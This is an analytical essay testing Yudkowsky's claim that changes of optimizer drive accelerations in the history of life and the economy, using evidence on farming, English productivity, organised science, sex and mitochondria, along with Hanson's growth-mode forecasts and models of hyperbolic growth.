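Farming and industry are the best-dated accelerations in human history. Archaeologists can date early crops and villages directly, and England has wage records going back to the 1200s. In both cases, researchers can ask whether faster growth came before or after a new way of finding and keeping ideas.

### How much farming sped up growth

When most people live near subsistence, better ways of getting food mainly produce more people, so population is the usual measure. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, estimated that the human economy doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, which became dominant around 4900 BC.

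*Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* describes Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel's comparison of 200 cemeteries, which suggests that the average number of births per woman in the Levant rose from 4.5 to 10 after farming began. If 4.5 births had kept the population stable and death rates had not changed, ten births would have more than doubled it every generation. Populations grew far more slowly, so death rates must have risen too. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* finds that farming sites held two to eight times as many people as foraging sites, but that collapses followed the early growth across Europe.

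The contrast with foragers is less clear than it appears from Hanson's two numbers. Present-day and historical forager populations can grow much faster than archaeological estimates imply. Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020) show in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?* that archaeological methods are too coarse to detect such growth, so the two kinds of estimate measure different things. A doubling time of 224,000 years is an average over many booms and crashes. Interval length affects measured rates of evolution in the same way.

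Some of the growth may also have begun before farming. Leonardi, Barbujani and Manica (2017), in *An earlier revolution*, reconstructed past population sizes from the genomes of living peoples in Africa, south-eastern Asia and Siberia. In every region, the ancestors of food producers already had larger effective populations 20,000 years ago than the ancestors of foragers. The gap widened about 12,000 to 10,000 years ago, around or just before food production started. *A model of long-term population growth* adds that populations grew roughly exponentially on nearly every continent during the past 11,700 years, whether or not people farmed. Farming clearly allowed much denser populations, but it may have been partly a result of population growth as well as a cause.

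### Writing and the first farmers

Yudkowsky's account of human history singles out writing, which changes how people keep ideas. The oldest known writing, from Mesopotamia, dates from a little before 3000 BC. It appeared nearly 6,000 years after farming began in the same region, and well over a thousand years after the farming economy became dominant in Hanson's account.

In *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*, his 2008 reply to Yudkowsky, Hanson allows that writing and farming "roughly" coincided, which concedes more than he needs to. He argues that writing is unlikely to have caused farming, because few people could write and what they wrote did little for farmers. He thinks people slowly got better at managing plants and animals until they knew enough to live off one place instead of wandering. Many of the earliest texts are records of grain, livestock and rations, which also suggests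 that farming led to writing.

Farming may have arisen from more than accumulated knowledge. *Human-Plant Coevolution* models it as a loop in which people encourage useful plants, the plants evolve to be more useful, and the growing human population then puts more pressure on its food supply. If this model is right, natural selection helped improve crops. People changed which plants left the most offspring, but the cycle of mutation, recombination and selection stayed the same.

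Yudkowsky did not claim that writing caused farming. Hanson inferred this from Yudkowsky's ranking of innovations, and Yudkowsky replied that he had not tried to derive such predictions. He valued farming for the extra brains and specialists it supported. In Henrich's model of skill, a hundredfold increase in learners (Yudkowsky's rough figure) adds 4.6 times the spread of their results to the change in skill each generation. This can turn a steady loss of skill into a steady gain, even if people learn no better than before.

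Farming greatly accelerated growth without a clear change of optimizer. The first farmers invented, tested and passed on techniques much as foragers did. The change of optimizer came later, with writing, when farming societies could support scribes. Hanson fits a single growth rate to world output from early farming to industry, with no separate jump after writing appeared. Yudkowsky distrusts output as a measure, but nobody has a better one for that period.

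### What organised science changed

Science is a stronger candidate for a change of optimizer because it alters all three parts of the search for ideas. Most obviously, it changes how ideas are tested. A farmer who tries a new seed sees one harvest a year, and the weather and soil may have changed along with the seed. An experimenter can vary the seed while holding the weather and soil constant. Experiments also help generate ideas by creating conditions that rarely occur in nature, such as a near-vacuum in a glass vessel.

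Publication changes how ideas are kept, because a published result outlives the person who found it and reaches strangers, who can combine it with their own results. Criticism then has people with no stake in the idea look for its errors. In Derex's wheel experiment, people who inherited a partial theory stopped exploring what it left out. Criticism addresses this weakness because a rival who wants to prove the theory wrong has a reason to explore those gaps.

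As Yudkowsky says, none of this changes the brain that does the thinking. The methods had also existed separately long before new institutions joined them together in the 1660s. The Royal Society of London began in 1660 and started its journal, the *Philosophical Transactions*, in 1665. The Academy of Sciences in Paris followed in 1666.

### When English productivity began to grow

If organised science began a faster epoch, productivity should have risen after the 1660s. Productivity here means the output an economy gets from given amounts of land, labour and capital. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated it for England from 1250 to 1870 using wages and population. In the simplest version of their model,

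w = φ + a − αl

where w is the logarithm of real wages, l is the logarithm of the number of workers, a is the logarithm of productivity, φ is a constant and α measures the importance of land. When the population grows, each worker has less land to work with, so wages fall. A change in productivity is whatever moves wages by more or less than the change in population would.

The Black Death of 1348 makes α easier to estimate because it abruptly reduced the number of workers while leaving the land as it was. Between 1300 and 1450, plagues halved the population and wages rose substantially. The population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. That could not have happened if productivity had grown much between those dates. Later in the seventeenth century, wages and population began to rise together.

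Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity in England did not grow before 1600, then grew about 2% per decade from 1600 to 1800 and about 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860. They found the same starting date with different wage series, population figures and estimates of days worked. Growth therefore began sixty years too early for the scientific societies to have started it. They suggest looking at earlier developments, including the Reformation, the decline of feudalism, international trade, and printing with the rise in literacy that came with it. Printing changed how people keep ideas, so a change of optimizer could still have caused the growth, but printing had reached England more than a century before 1600.

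The later rise to 5% is less certain, because it depends on how the model treats coal. Before steam power, energy came from food, animal feed and firewood, all of which needed land. By 1850 England used over ten times as much energy as in 1700, and nearly all of the increase came from coal. If the model keeps the importance of land constant, the estimate of productivity growth in the early industrial period is 16% per decade. The estimate drops to 5% if the model lets the importance of land fall, as it did by about half between 1760 and 1860. Its 95% range is 3% to 8%, which overlaps slightly with the range of 1% to 4% for the two centuries before.

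Science grew faster than the economy, but it too changed pace well after the 1660s. Hanson cites counts published in 1963 by the historian of science Derek de Solla Price. Journals and scientific societies doubled about every 30 years from 1650 to 1750, and journals have doubled about every 15 years since then. *Growth rates of modern science* (2014), which analyses the older works that modern papers cite, also finds a break near 1750. In one of its fits, the number of cited works grew by only 0.28% a year before 1753 and by 3.1% a year from then until 1928. Citations favour work that people still remember, so they only roughly measure how much early scientists published. A later study with the same title (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020) counted publications in four databases and found overall growth of 4.1% a year, a doubling every 17 years, which was slightly faster than British economic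 growth.

| Approximate date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 1600 | English productivity starts to grow |
| 1660s | Scientific societies and their journals begin |
| 1750 | The growth of journals speeds up |
| 1760 to 1780 | New textile machines and steam engines appear |
| 1810 | English productivity growth rises again |

This order rules out organised science as the cause of the first growth in productivity, but science may have helped to sustain and speed up later growth.

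### What drove the Industrial Revolution

The economic historian Joel Mokyr gives a scientific culture much of the credit for the Industrial Revolution. He argues that educated people in eighteenth-century Europe came to believe that systematic knowledge could improve production, and that societies, lectures and letters connected scholars with people who made things. *The Rise of the Engineer* (Hanlon, 2022) starts from the same puzzle as Mokyr. In a presentation of the work, Hanlon quotes Mokyr's remark that the surprising thing about the Industrial Revolution is that it "did not peter out like so many earlier waves of innovation". Better tools alone do not explain that, because earlier waves had produced better tools too.

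The steam engine is the best example for Mokyr's side. The first successful engines used atmospheric pressure, which experimenters had demonstrated in the mid-seventeenth century. The new spinning machines are a poor example because they needed clever mechanics and hardly any science.

Robert Allen, another economic historian, attributes Britain's lead to prices. British labour was expensive and British coal was cheap, so a machine that burned coal to save labour paid for itself in Britain but would have lost money elsewhere. The productivity estimates support the importance of coal, although they do not test his claim about wages. Prices can explain why people invented one kind of machine in one place better than they can explain why improvements continued for two centuries in one industry after another.

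A third account stresses skill. Meisenzahl and Mokyr (2011), in *The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution*, argue that Britain's advantage was its supply of able craftsmen, who made the many small improvements that turned new inventions into profitable machines. Since Mokyr co-wrote the paper, this account is better seen as a companion to the scientific one than as a rival.

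Hanson doubts that scientific thinking was the key to industry, because it had appeared in many times and places without being especially useful. He guesses that industry depended on networks of specialists who worked somewhat as scientists do, and that such networks could form only once the economy was large and dense enough. He notes that the number of scientific journals was already doubling every 15 years in 1750, when the world economy took about a century to double. The economy later grew about as fast as the number of journals had. He rightly calls this evidence weak, because many small things grow quickly before they become large.

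Hanlon's NBER paper *Engineers and the Industrial Revolution in 19th Century Britain* (2022) has more direct evidence for a similar idea. He finds that design work changed fundamentally during the Industrial Revolution, as engineering became a profession. Before that, people mostly invented alongside another trade. He concludes that this change made sustained technological progress possible.

Hanson's networks and Hanlon's engineers both changed how people generated and shared improvements, so either would count as a change of optimizer, though neither is quite what Yudkowsky meant by science. Industry therefore supports Yudkowsky's argument better than farming does. But if Hanson is right that the networks needed a large economy first, the new optimizer could not appear until growth under the old methods had made the economy large enough.

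### Discoveries per researcher

Science could have sped up discovery in two ways, by making each researcher more productive or by creating many more researchers. Economists separate these by writing the growth rate of ideas as the number of researchers multiplied by their research productivity. Let A be the stock of ideas, H the number of researchers and δ a constant. Then

growth rate of A = δH × A^(−β)

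If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers produces steady exponential growth, because each idea helps them find more. If β is above zero, growth keeps slowing unless the number of researchers keeps rising.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that research productivity was falling sharply in every industry, product and group of firms it examined. Its best-known example is Moore's law. Keeping it going took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

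The dispute over this result is partly about what counts as constant progress. An essay in an OECD book gives the example of American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, research effort stayed about the same and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. The growth rate fell from 1.5% to 1% a year as yields rose from about 100 to 150 bushels. Bloom and colleagues count this as declining research productivity. Others reply that the same effort kept producing the same gain. In the equation, this is the case where β equals one. Earlier gains in yield did nothing to speed up later ones, so the case also resembles Yudkowsky's bond owner who spends the interest each year.

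Several recent papers dispute the finding more directly. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed American firms from 1977 to 2021, when research spending tripled and growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat. Patents per dollar of research rose. A firm that raised its research spending by 10% could expect about 2.6% more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.8% more by the mid-2010s. The link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth did not weaken. Other factors held growth back, perhaps including weaker benefits from other firms' ideas. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas, and that the unpatented ones may matter more and have become harder to find.

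Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, reach a similar result for American manufacturing, where the return on an extra dollar of research has roughly doubled since the 1970s. But they infer that rivals now make innovations obsolete sooner. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren’t Getting Harder to Find* sums up the alternative to Bloom and colleagues' view, suggesting that ideas may only be harder to sell.

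These replies show that firms still get a good return from research, but not that a researcher adds as much to the whole economy as before, because a firm can profit from an invention that mostly takes customers from a rival. Both sides' results can be right if researchers keep producing new ideas at a healthy rate but each idea adds less to overall growth. Similarly, Lenski's bacteria kept accumulating beneficial mutations while their gains in fitness shrank.

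Price's older figures suggest that science was already growing mainly by adding people and papers. By his counts, important discoveries doubled every 20 years, journals every 15 and American engineers every 10. At those rates, a century would bring about 100 times as many journals but only 32 times as many important discoveries. The gap could be partly an illusion, because judging which discoveries are important takes hindsight. No comparable count exists for the centuries before 1660, so nobody can say whether the first members of the Royal Society discovered more per person than earlier scholars and craftsmen.

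## Whether the largest accelerations match the changes of optimizer

If changes of optimizer began the faster epochs, the sharpest accelerations in the history of life and culture should come soon after those changes. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in June 2008 and again that November.

### Hanson's ranking

In *Eliezer’s Meta-Level Determinism*, Hanson turned Yudkowsky's essay into a ranking of innovations by how much they speed up growth:

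1. a new dominant optimizer, meaning natural selection, then human brains with culture, then fully general AI;
2. an improvement to an existing optimizer, such as cells, sex, writing or science;
3. any other innovation that opens the way to further ones.

Hanson complained that Yudkowsky had offered no theoretical argument for this ranking, but he thought history could test it. If the ranking was right, natural selection and human culture should coincide with the largest jumps in growth, and cells, sex, writing and science with much smaller ones. Other innovations should have even smaller effects.

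Hanson first tested the ranking against the fossil record. One of his sources listed five dramatic events: the first cells (3.8 billion years ago), bacteria that grew in filaments (3.5), single-celled eukaryotes (1.8), sexual eukaryotes (1.1) and animals (0.6). Perhaps two of the five belonged to his second level, and none to the first. He added that the start of human culture is far less noticeable in the fossils than any of them. One reader objected that large mammals disappeared from North America at about the time people arrived, but this is weak evidence of how fast people were improving, even if it shows how much damage they could do. Hanson acknowledged that the fossil record is too poor for a close match, and concluded only that it does not strongly support the ranking.

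*Environmental phylogenetics supports a steady diversification of crown eukaryotes* (Sandin, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) used DNA from about 76,000 groups of organisms to estimate that the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes lived about 1,775 million years ago. That ancestor probably already had sex, so Hanson's third and fourth events may be one event. If so, his list supports Yudkowsky slightly better, because two of its four events would be changes of optimizer. The new date also puts the origin of sex much longer before the animals it supposedly helped to produce.

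Hanson thought the human record gave a clearer test. Humans, farming and industry each brought a jump in the growth rate, and the three jumps look similar in size, whereas the ranking implies that the first should be by far the largest. *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* (Hanson 2022) gives the doubling times. Before humans, the largest brain on Earth doubled in size about every 30 million years. The human population then doubled every quarter of a million years under hunting and every thousand years under farming, and the industrial economy doubles every fifteen years. The jumps are therefore about 120-fold, 240-fold and 60-fold, so the one that came with humans is the middle one in size.

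The figure of 120 is the weakest of the three because it compares the size of brains with the number of people. If brain size is the measure on both sides, growth sped up only about 17 times. Hominin brains grew from about 450 ml to 850 ml in 1.6 million years, a doubling every 1.7 million years. Hanson's claim that the jumps are similar therefore depends mainly on farming and industry.

### Yudkowsky's two answers

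Yudkowsky replied in June that Hanson was somewhat overinterpreting him. He had not thought of farming as a major innovation, and he took this as a sign of how differently he and an economist see history. In his terms, people learned that sowing seeds produces a crop six months later and told their children, which had no direct effect on optimization. Farming then fed far more people, and their numbers could make up for slightly worse thinking from poor nutrition. Tax collectors took the surplus crops, cities and specialists followed, and people in cities invented writing.

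Yudkowsky had written that after a change of optimizer "everything proceeds faster from there". Hanson asked in reply why we should worry that a future change would cause a speed-up if Yudkowsky did not mean that such changes had caused the speed-ups in history.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject on 21 November in two posts, *Observing Optimization* and *Life’s Story Continues*. In the first, he argued that even the direction of an effect can be unclear. Sex might produce more new species by speeding up evolution, or fewer by making a population share its genes, which could hold it together as one species. Sandin and colleagues found that the number of eukaryotic lineages increased slowly and steadily after their common ancestor. Their result is therefore some evidence against a burst of new species after sex began, but not against faster adaptation within each species.

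Yudkowsky also argued that Hanson's growth modes could not contradict him. A list of doubling times describes what happened without giving its causes, so nobody can use it to tell whether an innovation sped up the process that later produced farming or industry. He offered to abandon his own theory if Hanson had a simpler causal model that fitted the data. His point about doubling times is sound, but if growth rates are such weak evidence about optimizers, they cannot support his own account of the epochs either.

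In the second post, he denied that an innovation's impact is proportional to how deeply it changes the optimizer. Changes of optimizer are rare, so most of the record reflects how one innovation made others reachable. Of Hanson's events, he dismissed filamentous bacteria and single-celled eukaryotes with "Meh, so what" and placed animal bodies on the object level, which left only sex and arguably cells as changes of optimizer. Brains became more sophisticated between the first sexual animals and humans, but the optimizer changed little, so by his account about half a billion years that included the rise of fish, dinosaurs and mammals belong to one epoch.

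### Slope, resources and efficiency

To explain why the pace varies within an epoch, Yudkowsky splits optimization velocity into three quantities, which he lists in Hanson and Yudkowsky:

- the **slope**, or how good the designs near the current one are and how easy they are to find;
- the **resources**, such as the number of individuals in a population or the computing power available to a program;
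- the **efficiency**, a curve that gives the amount of search power the optimizer gets from a given amount of resources.

He writes no formula, but the three fit together roughly as

v = S × E(R)

where v is the velocity, S the slope, R the resources and E the efficiency curve. The curve depends on the optimizer's structure, so this is where a change of optimizer has its effect. A better way of digesting grass changes none of that structure. It may still raise the velocity, because the same land then feeds more animals and R goes up.

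For the bacteria of the earlier sections, the formula in small asexual populations is v = NUs², where the population N is the resource and the mutation rate U and the advantage s set the slope. Velocity plotted against N is therefore a straight line. In a large population, beneficial mutations compete and the curve flattens, so a hundredfold increase in N raised the velocity only 1.6 times. With ideal recombination, the same increase would raise it a hundredfold.

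On this account, sex should help a large population much more than a small one, as it did in Colegrave's experiments with algae. A change of optimizer can therefore occur long before the resources that make it valuable are available, so some delay between the two does not count against Yudkowsky's argument.

### What history could still refute

Nobody can measure the three quantities separately for the distant past, so Yudkowsky can fit his theory to any sequence of fossils or growth rates. If evolution sped up after a change of optimizer, he can credit the efficiency. If it did not, he can say the slope may have been poor at the time. If it sped up with no change of optimizer, he can say the slope must have improved.

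Parts of the theory are still testable. One is that a better optimizer is faster given the same slope and resources. Laboratories can hold both nearly constant, and the yeast experiments supported Yudkowsky, although the gain was modest. Another is that a change of optimizer should raise the pace permanently. *Approaches to Macroevolution*, a review of large-scale evolution, predicts that outside pressures will alter evolutionary rates temporarily, and major transitions that create new units of selection will alter them lastingly. Selection on a new kind of unit is not quite a new optimizer, but checking whether a change in pace lasts would distinguish an improvement in efficiency from a favourable stretch of slope.

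The rise of animals shows how hard that test is to apply. *Metazoan diversification characterized by elevated rates of evolution* (Guo, Roper-Smith and colleagues, 2026) traced 203 genes and 2,232 physical traits through the early animal family tree. Rates of change rose during the Ediacaran, just before the Cambrian, and peaked by the earliest Cambrian. They then appeared to fall steeply, which would make the acceleration temporary. But the researchers have no confidence in the fall, because their sample contains few recent splits between lineages. On long undivided branches, fast and slow periods average out and some changes go uncounted.

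In the same post as his reading of Hanson's events, Yudkowsky stated a different thesis: if optimization achieved all this without feeding back on itself, adding such feedback should have a dramatic effect. That thesis isn't about which past innovations mattered most, so findings about sex or farming could neither refute nor confirm it. Hanson closed by proposing, as common ground, that innovations that reach the optimizer may well be bigger on average, but that other features, such as how much new territory they open up, also help to predict their impact. Yudkowsky's November posts are compatible with that. His June claim that changes of optimizer structure the epochs of life and history was much stronger and, unlike the thesis about feedback, can be tested against the historical record.

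### Ten transitions compared

A row in this table fits if the optimizer changed and the pace rose fairly soon afterwards. The evidence for most rows comes from earlier sections.

| Transition | Change in the optimizer | Expected speed-up | Measured speed-up | Delay | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection, before 3.8 billion years ago | Copying with errors replaces blind search | From nothing | From nothing | None | Yes |
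| Cells, by 3.8 billion years ago | Selection compares groups of molecules | Large, no figure | No data | Unknown | Unclear |
| DNA, date unknown | More accurate copying | Longer genomes, perhaps slower adaptation | No data | Unknown | Unclear |
| Sex, about 1.8 billion years ago | Regular recombination | Up to 300-fold among ten million organisms | About 1.2-fold in yeast, no burst in fossils | About 1.2 billion years until large animals | No |
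| Animal bodies, about 0.6 billion years ago | None | None | About tenfold at the peak | Does not apply | No |
| Cumulative culture, by 600,000 years ago | Skills build up over generations | Large, no figure | Sixfold against animals over 1,000 years, 120-fold by Hanson's doubling times | Too gradual to date | Yes |
| Language, at least 135,000 years ago | People propose and criticise ideas in words | Large, no figure | No separate jump | Perhaps tens of thousands of years | Unclear |
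| Farming, about 11,000 years ago | None clear | Some, through larger numbers | About 240-fold in growth | Does not apply | No |
| Writing, before 3000 BC | Ideas outlast the people who had them | Faster, no figure | No separate jump | Over 4,000 years | No |
| Organised science, 1660s | Experiment, publication and criticism | Faster, no figure | About 60-fold in world growth, 2.5-fold in English productivity growth | About 150 years | Partly |

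Two of the ten rows fit, one fits partly, four do not fit, and three have too little data to judge. Natural selection is a weak test because nothing was accumulating improvements before it. Cumulative culture is the only informative match, but its date is uncertain enough that a match is easy to find.

Yudkowsky could fairly set aside animal bodies and farming, because he accepts that innovations outside the optimizer can have huge effects. Of the eight remaining rows, sex and writing still count against his view, because in both cases the optimizer changed and any visible acceleration came much later.

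The column of expected speed-ups is a bigger problem for his argument than the count. Only sex has a calculated figure, and the laboratory result is far below it. For the other changes, any increase would count as a success. The measured speed-ups are also in different quantities, including yeast growth, animal traits, numbers of people and economic output, so comparing their sizes cannot settle Hanson's ranking either.

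Whether farming fits depends partly on what counts as a change of optimizer. In his 2022 post, Hanson calls the major accelerations "meta-innovations", meaning changes in how people or organisms try new things and spread the better versions. That is close to a change of optimizer. He suspects that farming linked scattered groups into one network of travel, trade and conquest, and that industry came from European experts sharing techniques through mathematics and Latin. If he is right, farming fits, science fits better, and the count rises to four of ten. He also says that sex, language and writing did not seem to change the growth rate when they appeared, and treats them as plausibly important conditions that were not enough alone.

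This would concede a lot to Yudkowsky if the causes were well established. But Hanson calls his account of farming plausible "though hardly surely" right, and says the cause of industry is the least certain of all. He also found these causes by looking for something that could explain the jumps in growth, which is circular in the same way as inferring modern minds from the burst of new artifacts.

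### Mitochondria and oxygen

Accelerations that look like the work of a new optimizer may have other causes. The biggest candidate in early life is the mitochondrion, which supplies energy to complex cells and descends from a bacterium that came to live inside another cell.

Bacteria generate most of their energy across their cell membrane and need genes close by to control it, so a very large bacterium carries many copies of its whole genome. *Energetics and genetics across the prokaryote-eukaryote divide* compares a giant bacterium with an amoeba, each adjusted to 100 billion letters of DNA. It assumes that each needs 26,000 copies of the genes that control its energy supply. For the bacterium, that means 26,000 genomes of 3.8 million letters, or about 99 billion letters. The amoeba needs only 26,000 mitochondrial genomes of 30,000 letters, or about 0.8 billion, which leaves more than 99%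 of its DNA free to evolve in other ways.

According to *Early evolution without a tree of life*, Nick Lane and William Martin argued in 2010 that mitochondria gave complex cells 10,000 to 100,000 times more energy per gene, compared with a factor of only 20 from using oxygen. The size of this advantage is disputed. *Revisiting the hypothesis of an energetic barrier to genome complexity* (Chiyomaru and Takemoto, 2020) used a larger dataset, allowed for cell size and shared ancestry, and found smaller differences than earlier work had reported.

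Even the original figures do not show how fast complex cells evolved. Complex cells have about 500 times as much DNA as bacteria on average but only about four times as many genes. Extra energy also does not change copying, mutation or selection, so in Yudkowsky's terms it mainly improves the slope, by supplying enough energy for more designs. If complex cells did evolve faster, mitochondria could have caused it without any change of optimizer.

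*Disparate Rates, Differing Fates* (Schopf 1995) describes the microbes that dominated the early Earth as sexless and, in many cases, extraordinarily slow to evolve. Later plants and animals reproduced sexually and evolved faster, but they also had mitochondria, large bodies and more oxygen, so the contrast is not clear evidence that sex sped up evolution.

Oxygen explains delays better than it explains speed. *Stagewise oxygenation of the Earth's atmosphere and oceans*, a recent review, treats it as a condition that permitted new forms of life rather than a single trigger. Much of the ocean stayed short of oxygen long after the air had some, so living things responded late. This would help explain the long gap between the origin of sex and the appearance of large animals. Oxygen explains the timing of the early eukaryotes' main advances less well. *Oxygenation, Life, and the Planetary System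 during Earth's Middle History* finds no clear environmental change that matches those advances, and suggests that the slow evolution of the genes that control development may have set the timing.

A broader version of the environmental argument covers the whole history of life. *Intelligence & Language*, a page on Astrobiology.com, summarises a proposal that the planet became habitable for complex cells, animals and humans in turn, and that each arose fairly quickly once conditions allowed. If so, a faster optimizer would not have produced animals or humans much sooner. Hanson, in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, objects that the major steps are spread roughly evenly over Earth's history, and that the typical gap between them is about as long as the time life on Earth has left. He thinks this pattern would be expected if several steps were extremely improbable, and would otherwise be a remarkable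 coincidence. The dispute is unresolved, and neither side explains the dates by the speed of the optimizer.

### Coal and industrial growth

Industry is the one recent row that partly fits, but fossil fuels complicate the match. Hanson measures industry by output, which grows when people burn more coal even if they are no better at finding ideas. Even in the English productivity estimates described earlier, most of the apparent industrial jump depends on how the model treats coal.

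Coal cannot be the whole explanation, though. People had burned it for heat for centuries, but it could drive machinery only after inventors had built a working steam engine. A new fuel raises growth only while its use keeps rising, so sustained growth needed a stream of further inventions for using it. Coal still makes the 60-fold jump a poor measure of how much faster people were finding improvements. The rise in English productivity growth from about 2% to 5% per decade is closer to what Yudkowsky means by velocity, but it leaves out ideas that had not yet raised productivity.

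## Whether a few cases can support a law

Even if every acceleration had followed a change of optimizer, the pattern would rest on a handful of cases. Hanson's paper on growth modes is the most explicit attempt to forecast from so few. He divides two million years of economic history into a few eras of steady exponential growth and works out what the next era would be like if the pattern continued.

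### Hanson's three modes

Hanson revised the paper several times between 1998 and the end of 2000. The May 2000 version uses 54 estimates of world product, the total value of what everyone produces. The economic historian Brad DeLong built most of the series from population figures.

To join one mode to the next, Hanson used the formula

C(x, y) = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

where x and y are the outputs of the old and new modes, and a sets how sharply the new one takes over. If a is 1, the two outputs simply add up. If a is very large, the economy switches almost at once to whichever mode is bigger. If a is close to zero, the transition drags on for a very long time. The best fit put a at 2.4 for farming, which pushed hunting aside, and at 0.094 for industry, which grew up alongside farming.

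| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Halvings of the previous doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 7.3 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.9 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 7.2 |

Each mode therefore grew roughly 150 to 250 times as fast as the one before. Hanson assumes that the next speed-up will come from the same distribution as these three. Dividing the 6.3-year doubling time by each past speed-up gives a new doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. At 2.3 weeks, the economy would grow more in the first six years after the change became noticeable than it had in the previous two million years.

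Hanson's forecast changed as he revised the paper. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, an early announcement of the work, Hanson (1998) expected a doubling time between one month and four years. In the abstract of the December 2000 version, he says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

Hanson's fit gives a doubling time of 6.3 years for the world economy once the slow transition to industry is complete, but the economy has never doubled that fast. When Hanson wrote, it was doubling about every 15 years. The fit implies that world product should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019. David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, reports in a plain-language account that it only doubled. DeLong's series adds an allowance for improvements in the quality of goods, but at the same pace this would raise actual growth only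 to about 2.3-fold.

### What three speed-ups can predict

The narrow range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks only repeats the three values that went in. A standard formula predicts the next value from n earlier ones:

m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here m is the average of the earlier values, s is their standard deviation, and t is a factor that grows as the sample shrinks. For a 95% range, t is about 2 in a large sample and 4.3 with three cases. Hanson's speed-ups average 7.47 halvings with a standard deviation of 0.38, so the next speed-up should fall between 5.6 and 9.3 halvings. That would cut the doubling time from 6.3 years to between 3.5 and 48 days.

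This calculation assumes that there will be another mode, that the speed-ups are independent draws from one bell-shaped distribution, and that the fitted doubling times are exact. It also assumes that Hanson has divided history into the right modes, and his own paper gives a reason to doubt this. When he fitted the same data with a plain sum of four exponentials, he needed an extra mode between farming and industry, which began in 1730 and doubled every 58 years. The speed-ups in that fit are 7.2, 8.1, 3.9 and 1.9 halvings, and the formula gives doubling times from about 3 hours to nearly 500 years. The upper end is far slower than growth today.

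The two fits have the same number of adjustable parameters and almost the same average error, 1.7% with three modes and 1.8% with four, so the data barely favour the three-mode fit. Hanson prefers it partly because he could not find a natural interpretation for the 58-year mode.

The narrow range is also sensitive to smaller choices. Excluding the first jump, which starts from brain size rather than world product, leaves a sample of two. Replacing the fitted 6.3 years with the actual 15 reduces the industrial speed-up to 5.9 halvings.

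| Speed-ups used | Starting doubling time | 95% range for the next doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 7.3, 7.9, 7.2 (three modes) | 6.3 years | 3.5 to 48 days |
| 7.3, 7.9, 5.9 (industry as observed) | 15 years | about 1 day to nearly 4 years |
| 7.9, 7.2 (without brains) | 6.3 years | about 1.4 hours to 7 years |
| 7.2, 8.1, 3.9, 1.9 (sum of four) | 15 years | about 3 hours to nearly 500 years |

Hanson tested both fits by using only data up to 1900 to forecast the next century. World product actually grew 37-fold. The sum of four exponentials forecast 35-fold growth, but the three-mode fit, which is behind the precise forecast, gave only 22-fold, mainly because it put industry's takeover in 2060 instead of 2020. The three-mode fit did estimate the new doubling time well, at 6.4 years, and Hanson concludes that his estimates of growth rates are more reliable than his estimates of timing.

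The timing of the next mode is very uncertain. If each mode increases world product by a similar factor, the next should have arrived in 1976 or 1996, before Hanson published. If the industrial mode lasts for as many doublings as the growth of brains did, the date is 2072. Other assumptions give dates from 2067 to 2120. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson says the change should come "within a century or so" and take less than five years. One reader objected that a forecast so distant hardly counts as a prediction, since most people who heard it will be dead before anyone can check it.

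In *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky sees no very strong reason why growth modes should follow any pattern in their timing or speed, but he considers Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess if they do. That seems fair, since the three-mode fit shows that a much faster mode would be consistent with the past, which is a far weaker claim than predicting a doubling time of two weeks.

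### One curve instead of several modes

Other researchers describe the same history without any modes. On their view, the growth rate rises smoothly with the size of the economy:

growth rate of y = s × y^B

where y is world product or population, and s and B are constants. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is above zero, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. Economists call this hyperbolic growth.

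If B = 0.55, each doubling takes 68% as long as the one before. If the doubling from 2000 to 2019 was typical, the next would take 13 years, the one after that 9, and then 6. All the doublings after 2019 would fit into about 41 years, so output would become infinite around 2060.

The usual explanation is a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, everyone can use an idea at once, and better technology feeds more people. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer fitted a model of this kind to population estimates for the million years up to 1960 and found a B of 1.22. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, estimated 0.55 from world product since 10,000 BC. His model adds random shocks, such as plagues, which alter later growth. Most of the historical figures fall near the middle of the range it predicts. Projected forward, the model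 gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output, give or take 16 years, and a chance of about 1 in 10^69 that output never explodes.

Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest and could either surge or collapse. He doesn't expect infinite output. An earlier forecast of this type has failed. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues calculated, apparently as a joke, that the human population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The population growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved.

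If hyperbolic growth is the right description, the farming and industrial revolutions can be explained without a change of optimizer. On Roodman's graph, both appear as "gentle ripples" on one long climb. His model also contains a feedback loop of the kind that Yudkowsky said the past lacked. In Yudkowsky's terms, though, the loop increases resources by adding brains and does not change the brains themselves.

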